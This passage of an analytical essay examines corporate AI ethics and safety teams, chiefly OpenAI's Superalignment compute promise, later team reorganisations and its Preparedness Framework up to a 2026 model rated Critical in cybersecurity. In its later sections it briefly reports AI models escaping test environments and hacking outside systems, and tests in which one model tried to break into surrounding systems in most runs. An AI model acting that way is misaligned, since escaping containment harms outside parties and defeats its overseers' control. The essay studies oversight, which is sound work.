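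The wider literature shows the same split. Deng and colleagues report that before 2023, companies that tested for fairness usually did so because of an individual advocate or a public incident. Later studies describe specialist jobs, established testing procedures and, in some cases, performance targets that include documentation. Vaast, whom they cite, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners thought AI ethics had become more important over that time. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, from 2019 to 2025, report that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

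That count shows how common the complaint is, but not how serious the neglect was at any one company. Most of the studies rely on practitioners' accounts, and a practitioner at a company with generous resources may still want more. Neglect seems to be worse at startups than at large companies, because startups are fighting to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

### Disagreements about power and rules

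Researchers and ethics workers disagree about whether champions should be able to stop a product. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on fairness and related projects. Their companies tended to react only to outside pressure, held nobody accountable, and had incentives that conflicted with the work. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended giving people at every level of an organisation some ability to veto. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted the authority to require changes before a launch.

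Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed disagreed. They thought their job was to provide good information, and that the final call should belong to product managers, who also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. One of them was frustrated by how often product teams compromised on ethics, but still thought this was the right arrangement. Ahlawat and colleagues suspect that some of them had simply adjusted to having no authority. Even if so, their argument has some force, because a specialist with a veto and no responsibility for the product has little reason to approve anything risky.

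Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) are more pessimistic about what any new procedure can achieve. As Ali and colleagues summarise their argument, people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley have to work within three beliefs that conflict with their goals: that technology can solve most problems, that the most talented people rise to the top, and that the market is the best guide to what to build. Deng and colleagues report that Metcalf, Moss and boyd found companies adopting fairness tools mainly for public relations, and telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

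Ali and colleagues accept much of this, but concentrate on obstacles that a company could remove, such as late reviews and missing metrics. If the obstacles are mainly practical, compulsory early reviews should change products, whereas if beliefs are the real problem, companies will adopt the reviews and carry on as before. The applied scientist whose findings did not matter worked at a company that already had the procedures, which supports the view that beliefs are the problem. But other participants in the same study said formal release reviews gave them a stronger position in negotiations.

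The effect of vague laws is also disputed. "Sienna", a social scientist who spoke to Ali and colleagues, found it hard to win support for her work when neither the law nor the research was clear about what fairness required. But Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy which found that companies unsure of what the rules required relied on their own privacy experts, who gained independence and power. Ahlawat and colleagues cite later work by Waldman, who argues that vague privacy laws let companies define compliance to suit themselves, and that courts then came to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of compliance. A vague law may therefore raise a champion's standing inside the company while doing little for the people it is supposed to protect.

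### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Three well-known cases show what can happen to ethics work when a company loses the people leading it or breaks up their team. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet Google's publication standard because it ignored relevant research.

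Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had been gathering evidence about how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

The team's work continued. Google brought its responsible-AI teams together under Marian Croak, a vice-president, and the disputed paper came out in March 2021. Gebru and Mitchell had also helped to develop "model cards", which describe what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and "datasheets", which do something similar for training data. Deng and colleagues report that companies have used both more in recent years. These practices therefore spread through the industry after two of their main champions had left Google, probably in part because the methods were public and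 any company could copy them.

The freedom to publish criticism of an employer's main technology is much harder to copy than methods such as model cards, which have spread. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that these methods give authority to what can be expressed in numbers, and so risk pushing aside people's lived experience as a legitimate part of AI ethics. If he is right, companies kept the part of the work that was easiest for them to adopt.

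Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, while eliminating 10,000 jobs across the company. The team had helped designers and engineers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. It had about 30 members at its largest, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. Microsoft said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying those principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules.

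Microsoft kept the written rules and the office in charge of them. Its research continued too. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues work at Microsoft Research. But Microsoft lost a group whose job was to turn the rules into design decisions, which the interviews suggest is the hardest part. Its staff in product teams may have taken over that job, but we can't tell from a headcount whether they had the time or authority to do it.

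Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The interviews partly support this arrangement. Ethics workers inside product or engineering departments hear about launches sooner, and Gabriel complained that he heard too late. However, their new managers have product goals to meet, and a dispersed team no longer has a leader to argue for it when budgets are tight.

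The Microsoft and Meta cases came during widespread layoffs in the technology industry, so hostility to ethics work is not the only possible explanation. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after taking part. They thought their teams were especially likely to be cut because companies saw the work as an optional cost. After one company laid off a senior ethics employee, a participant informally took on some of the work as a volunteer, so the company could truthfully have said that the work had continued.

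### How far this applies to frontier safety

Nearly all of this evidence comes from advocates, who have reasons to think their work deserves more support. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also includes people who are not advocates. The researchers set out to improve the templates, checklists and audits at one technology organisation. They sat in on meetings, talked to developers and interviewed two champions from the governance team and three data scientists. The bigger problem, they found, was that practitioners felt disconnected from the process and resisted it.

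Data scientists who say that responsible AI does not apply to their model are sometimes right. Interviews with champions cannot show when, and research on innovation has found that champions back poor projects as readily as good ones. It is also hard to tell which way refusals to be interviewed bias the results. Confidentiality agreements probably keep some of the worst disputes out of these studies, but people who are content at work may have less reason to volunteer.

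Most interviewees worked on fairness or the ethics of ordinary products, while frontier safety staff are often concerned with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. A frontier champion's job should be easier in some ways. Leaders have a selfish reason to listen, because a catastrophe would badly damage the company too, and very few people have the skills to run the tests. But measurement is probably harder. A fairness team can count how often a product fails for one group of users, while a safety team may have to use test results to argue about something that has never happened. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can temporarily make that case easier to argue, as elections did for social media staff.

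The other two barriers seem likely to exist at frontier laboratories too, since these laboratories compete to release models quickly, and OpenAI alone has reorganised its safety teams several times. But this is reasoning by analogy, because there appears to be no published interview study of how frontier safety staff gain influence or what happens to their work after a colleague leaves.

Such a study is possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with research scientists, including seven at frontier AI companies and at least four who had left one. Participants were anonymous by default and could review their quotations before publication. The questions were about whether AI will automate AI research, but similar terms might persuade safety staff to talk about their own influence. Repeating the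 interviews after a reorganisation, as Vaast did after three years, would show which practices had survived. The researchers would also need to interview the product managers and executives who received the safety team's advice, because they know why they followed or ignored it.

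## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the teams that followed it

There is no interview study of frontier safety staff to draw on, so the history of their teams has to come from company announcements, press reports and court testimony. OpenAI's Superalignment team is easier to study than most because the company announced it with a specific resource figure, 20% of compute. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. It also closed two other teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment by February 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single AI system about as capable as a person.) The three teams had different jobs and overlapped in time, though press reports often treat them as successors to one another.

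### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, in a post titled *Introducing Superalignment*. The company hoped to learn within four years how to control superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans. Developers train today's models partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer supervise the models reliably.

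The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI do what people intend. It would then use vast amounts of compute to have the system do much more of this research. The plan had three steps:

1. Find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging.
2. Check the resulting model by searching automatically for problems in its behaviour and its internal workings.
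3. Deliberately train misaligned models, to see whether the team's methods catch the worst problems.

Since the plan depended on compute, the promised 20% mattered as much as the staff.

The team's leaders had much more standing than the typical ethics entrepreneur. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, made the problem his main research focus. Jan Leike was already OpenAI's head of alignment, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported a post in which he said most of his earlier team had joined the new one. OpenAI was therefore, to some extent, expanding and renaming a group it already had.

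### What 20% meant

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. Near the top of the post, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

Read literally, "secured to date" limits the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but it was easy to take it for a fifth of all the company's compute. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought. Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount" did not make clear which reading was correct.

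Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes its promise. It uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use every year after that.

| Year | Compute the company uses | A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly | A fifth of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5% of the year's compute) | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 (1.25%) | 80 |
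| 4 | 800 | 5 (about 0.6%) | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 | 20 | 300 |

A safety team given a fifth of each year's compute would receive 15 times as much as one given a fifth of the original amount. If the company promised only the smaller amount, by the fourth year it could keep that promise while giving the team well under 1% of its compute.

The timing was just as unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published by Fortune, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never gave it a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise had a number and a time limit but no schedule, so if OpenAI could leave most of the computing power to the fourth year, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken its word.

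### The refused requests

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not hand over the full 20% at the start. It is weaker evidence against the more lenient readings, because spreading the 20% evenly over four years would have given the team only about 4% by May 2024, and Kahn does not say how much it actually got.

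OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and between reviews researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said that senior leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The company may have planned to provide most of the compute later, but if so, it apparently never told the team.

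Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People close to a team are also likely to sympathise with it. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported it in milder terms under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

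OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute before either leader resigned, so the resignations cannot have caused the refusals. In the grid of possible outcomes, this case therefore belongs first under "the champion stays, the company breaks the commitment", at least on the stricter readings of the promise. A co-founder and the head of alignment were both publicly tied to a numerical promise, yet they could not get the company to deliver the compute.

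Five of the sources said that the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. People familiar with the team said that he had no access to its work afterwards and played no part in running it. They also said he had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. If so, he lost his influence on the company about six months before he resigned, and the effect of losing him should be measured from November 2023 rather than from his resignation.

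Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The timing of the shortage matters for judging how much a champion can do. If it began after November, Sutskever had been protecting the team, and losing him as an advocate hurt it. If it was just as bad in the summer of 2023, he could not secure the compute even when he was chief scientist and on the board. Both accounts could be partly right if the team was always short of compute and the shortage got worse after November. Even then, Sutskever's loss of influence would not be the only possible explanation, because OpenAI's products may have needed more compute during the same months.

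### The resignations and the end of the team

Leike explained his resignation publicly on 17 May 2024, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, and that his disagreement with the company's leaders had reached a breaking point. He urged the remaining employees to change the culture.

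In a very different farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported. Two years later, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His farewell therefore does not show that he thought closing the team was harmless.

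OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It folded their work into its wider research effort. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities but left for Anthropic in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by late that month.

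Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they were grateful to him and that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work with each new model. They called for rigorous testing, strong security and a close link between what staff learned from models and what they did next. Kahn interprets this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models under development. The change was mainly in which models the work was meant to make safe, since the Superalignment team had never planned to rely on theory alone. When OpenAI announced the team, it said that the team could study many of the problems through experiments on existing models.

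Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI had abandoned the problem. He reasoned that people who believe AI could be catastrophic have few better places to work on the danger than a leading laboratory, so the researchers would have left only if OpenAI had stopped supporting that work. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this because the team's two leaders could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. Leike, for example, had helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made chatbots useful. Salib also thought that even if OpenAI's leaders had come to see the danger differently, it was reckless to disband the team within a year of calling its work vital.

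This is a reasonable argument about Leike, who gave the same explanation himself. It is less convincing about Sutskever, whose part in the board crisis gave him another obvious reason to leave. Salib also gives little attention to the possibility that OpenAI's leaders still took the danger seriously but thought a separate team was the wrong way to deal with it. This view would not explain why they refused the team's requests for compute while it still existed.

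The staff who stayed at OpenAI lost their team, though some of the research seems to have continued. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. Her title does not show how much compute OpenAI devotes to controlling AI more capable than people, as opposed to making the next model behave well.

### How OpenAI restated the promise

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it still planned to honor its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so and, if it no longer planned to, what the actual percentage would be. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise over multiple years (NDTV, 2024).

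Altman described the promise more broadly. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024), he said that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon's letter also said the company had never intended the compute for one team alone.

OpenAI has a point about the team, since it said in the original 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But the stated purpose was to solve superintelligence alignment, and in the same post OpenAI listed its work on the safety of ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate from what the new team would do. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes all of that, OpenAI could reach 20% partly by counting work it was already doing.

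OpenAI therefore nominally kept the promise after the team ended, but widened it to cover every kind of safety work, which made it harder to check. While the Superalignment team existed, its members could compare their budget with the promised fifth and see that it fell short. Checking the wider promise also required deciding what counted as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, makes the model safer and the product easier to sell, so a company could label the compute as safety work or product development. Altman did not say how OpenAI would count the compute or how much it had provided so far.

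### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left OpenAI in October 2024. His team assessed whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI and advised the company's leaders on what to do, while Superalignment had worked on a technical problem. Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the team had worried particularly about a few companies gaining too much power through AI, according to Piedmont Exedra. She described Superalignment as a separate team that existed at the same time.

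Brundage's departure was much friendlier than Leike's. In his farewell messages, he said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted more freedom to publish and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. He may still have had a deeper disagreement with the company, but these facts are poor evidence that he left because it had rejected his advice.

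OpenAI spread the team's staff across the company. Its economic researchers went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Brundage arranged to pass some other projects to Mission Alignment. Campbell testified that the company gave staff the chance to find other jobs there, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

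The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was about to disband both AGI Readiness and Superalignment, but Superalignment had already closed in May. Courthouse News reported only that she left at the end of the year, after two safety teams had been disbanded, which fits the other evidence. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's, and it would mislead anyone trying to work out whether OpenAI closed both teams in a single decision.

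OpenAI does not appear to have made a measurable promise about AGI Readiness like its 20% commitment. The economic research had a good chance of continuing, because it gained a senior leader who needed it. The team's advice to executives was probably more vulnerable, because research projects can be divided among several teams, but someone still has to look across all of them and tell the chief executive that the company is not ready.

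### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, about a month before AGI Readiness closed, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and helped make sure the company's own operations were consistent with it.

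Despite its similar name, Mission Alignment was at least partly about aligning OpenAI with its mission, whereas Superalignment aimed to align AI with what people intend. AGI Readiness handed some of its projects to Mission Alignment, which gives it a better claim than Superalignment to be the team's predecessor, although Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment seemed to be Superalignment's successor.

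*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the team's work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more technical than the account in Platformer. The team may have done some of both kinds of work, but it could not have replaced Superalignment's research programme, because it had only about seven members, compared with the 25 or so who remained on Superalignment at the end.

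By February 2026, OpenAI had moved all seven to other teams. According to Data Phoenix, the company called this a routine reorganisation and said they were doing similar work elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", studying how AI would change the world. Because he stayed at the company, a count of resignations would not show the change. He can influence what executives think about in his new role, but he no longer has a team checking whether the company's operations fit its mission.

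Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving after nearly nine years. AINauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no single incident had prompted the decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories. The heads of safety and ethics, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source describes the departures as a long-overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. Because commercial executives left too, Achiam's exit alone is weak evidence of the company's attitude to safety.

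It is also hard to say what became of Mission Alignment's work. OpenAI's mission statement outlasted the team, but "benefits all of humanity" is too vague to count as a safety commitment. Other staff could take over explaining the mission, but checking whether the company follows it is harder to divide among them, because the people checking may then report to the managers whose decisions they are supposed to question.

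### Separate teams or specialists everywhere

Some safety experts thought closing Superalignment might be an improvement. Several of them told The Information in May 2024 that keeping the team apart from OpenAI's other researchers could have been a problem all along, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. Researchers who build models may be more willing to listen to someone on their own team than to someone from another.

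OpenAI made a similar case for its July 2026 merger of safety and research, which put both under Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was training models more often and releasing them more quickly, so safety work needed more coordination than ever. But faster releases also put more pressure on the executive in charge of both safety and research to favour speed.

Superalignment was a weak check on Altman's power even when it was a separate team. It had its own leaders and a public promise, but research executives still decided how much compute it got. Without a protected budget, a separate team can object to a decision but has little power to change it. This complicates the argument of critics who feared that the 2024 change would give Altman more power.

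Even so, a separate team has advantages that are easy to lose. Its leader can argue for it when the company divides up compute. Its members can see when the company has given them less than it promised, and they can tell a journalist. If OpenAI had spread those 25 people across the company in 2023, each might have noticed a shortage of compute on one project, but probably none would have known that the total was far below the promised 20%.

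The best arrangement probably depends on the type of safety work. Testing the next model or teaching it to refuse dangerous requests helps the people who have to release it, so safety specialists on product and research teams should find support from their colleagues. Research on AI that does not exist yet offers those teams very little before their next deadline. It is therefore the work most likely to lose out when budgets are shared, and the strongest candidate for a separate team with compute that other managers cannot take away.

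Frequent reorganisation can undermine either arrangement. Axios, citing Wired, reported in August 2026 that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" while the company was dealing with models that had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. This was a particularly bad time for staff to be working out who was responsible for what, though the timing does not prove that the reorganisation contributed to those incidents.

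## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after its first leaders

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out in detail what staff test, who sees the results and what the company must do if a model crosses a threshold. Superalignment, by contrast, had a public promise but almost no procedure for keeping it. All three people who have headed the Preparedness team since OpenAI published the framework in December 2023 have moved to other work, but the company still applies the framework. It is therefore a good test of whether a written rule can outlast the people who began it, as long as we also check whether its requirements have changed.

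### How the framework works

The current version, from April 2025, tracks three risks, which OpenAI chose using five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm, and staff must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be very large, go beyond what people could do with the tools available in 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target when given only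 a goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, because a thief, an employee or the model itself could do harm before release. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified the safeguards for Critical capability.

Some safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model. OpenAI can watch for misuse, give access only to customers it trusts, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards are meant to stop the model from causing harm on its own. Staff can monitor its actions, restrict its access to the internet, and test whether it stays within its instructions.

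Staff check whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests and comparing the results with scores they set in advance. They can add "deep dives", slower investigations by experts or outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and then advises the chief executive, who decides. OpenAI does not have to name the group's members, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them is a safety champion.

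### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff had to rate each risk from Low to Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none of those ratings was above High. The company revised much of the framework in April 2025.

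| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Tracked | Left to other company rules |
| **Nuclear and radiological threats** | Tracked | Moved to a list for further research |
| **Models that replicate or act alone for long periods** | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Moved to the research list |
| **AI that speeds up AI research** | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked separately |
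| **Condition for release** | Risk with safeguards no higher than Medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| **Timing of tests** | Before, during and after training | Before each covered release, and earlier if OpenAI expects a severe risk |
| **Regular reports** | Monthly, to the advisory group, company leaders and the board | None; staff report on each covered release |
| **Outside checks** | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible |
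| **Emergency drills** | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority |
| **Preparedness team** | Named, with a list of duties | Not mentioned |

Some of the changes made the framework stronger. The first version had little on the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes, while the second has a separate set of safeguards for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, welcomed the addition and found the new structure more sensible. But the comparison also objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, and so had not committed itself to much.

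OpenAI dropped the second set of ratings because, it said, repeating the same tests on a model with safeguards was a "flawed approach". It decided to examine each safeguard separately instead. This makes sense, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may look harmless until someone finds a way around the refusals. However, outsiders could have seen that a rating of High exceeded the old limit of Medium, and the new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk gives them no such limit to check against.

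Between 2023 and 2025, the Critical threshold became easier to meet in cybersecurity and harder to meet in biology. In 2023, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting zero-days "across all software projects", which probably no model could ever do. The 2025 wording requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI would have to act sooner. In biology, the 2023 definition included models that could help anyone make a known weapon. The 2025 definition leaves this out and covers only highly dangerous new threats and models that can complete the whole process without people.

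Moving autonomy to the research list looks more important after the attack on Hugging Face. The list includes a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026. In 2025, the company thought it did not yet understand this danger well enough to track it fully, but it still required a report on safeguards against the model itself if the model had also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI had removed a Critical threshold for this kind of danger 15 months before the attack, though full tracking might not have prevented it.

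*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disputed OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion. It accepted that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem, but argued that OpenAI still had to do its part. The company said it would rely partly on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A description of good behaviour is also a weaker safeguard than the 2023 rule, which would have required OpenAI to stop developing a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, unless the company could reduce the risk.

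The framework lasted partly because OpenAI had removed the Preparedness team from the text, and this may be the change that mattered most to its survival. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised a dedicated team "on the ground" with its own list of duties. Breaking up the team while those clauses were in force would have violated the framework. By July 2026, OpenAI could break up the team without violating it.

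### Three heads in two and a half years

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the Preparedness team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. The company told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement thought the new role looked much less prominent than his old one, according to The Information. Reasoning was an important area of research and the move may have suited him, so it does not show that he had lost an argument over safety.

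His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025 and announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI published the second version of the framework the next day. A company spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it. If so, he helped shape a framework that other people would have to apply.

The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken charge of all its governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The company says the framework guided this response. If so, the framework could work without a single person in charge of Preparedness, but the evidence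 is OpenAI's own account of its conduct.

OpenAI nevertheless filled the post again in February 2026, with Dylan Scandinaro. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote publicly about the risk of extreme and even irrecoverable harm. The same month, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Scandinaro had Altman's support and an urgent problem to work on, but he held the job for only about five months.

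In July, Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, including the tests for dangerous capabilities, left as OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also reports critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. The interviews with responsible-AI staff lend some support to both sides.

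The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relies on the Financial Times report, so it does not independently confirm the disbanding.

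Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, much like OpenAI's arrangement in 2025, and they disagree more about what to call this than about the facts. The arrangement keeps the experts close to the engineers, but a danger that falls between two subjects is easier to miss, and nobody below Jain is responsible for all the risks together. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios. By August, the people who ran Preparedness and safety systems at the start of the summer and the person who chaired the advisory group in 2025 had all left those jobs.

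### What OpenAI did about Astra

The most serious test came almost immediately. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

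On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a wider slowdown. Its two-week training pause had covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and the early results from Astra.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It had also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control. The rating led OpenAI to initially limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

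On the same day, the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave a model the chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. It planned to add monitoring that would catch some of the forbidden requests that Astra did not refuse.

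It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting development. It continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused for future versions of the model. The framework permits this if OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. But the 2025 document lists detailed safeguards only for High, and until 1 September OpenAI had not publicly described what Critical safeguards had to achieve. The company may have settled the standard internally before then, but outsiders cannot check.

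OpenAI also did not meet the expectation it stated in April 2025, that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it rated Astra by the 2025 definition. The expectation was weaker than a promise, but OpenAI had 16 months to complete the update.

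The 2023 version included an imaginary case very similar to this one, in which the Preparedness team forecasts that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the advisory group fast-tracks a response. In 2026, OpenAI announced its suspicions within days of testing a model that already existed. It had dropped the monthly reports in which such a forecast would have appeared, and it had changed the head of Preparedness three times. Either change could have shortened the warning, as could unexpectedly fast progress, which a better-staffed team might also have failed to predict.

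### The autumn pauses and a model held back

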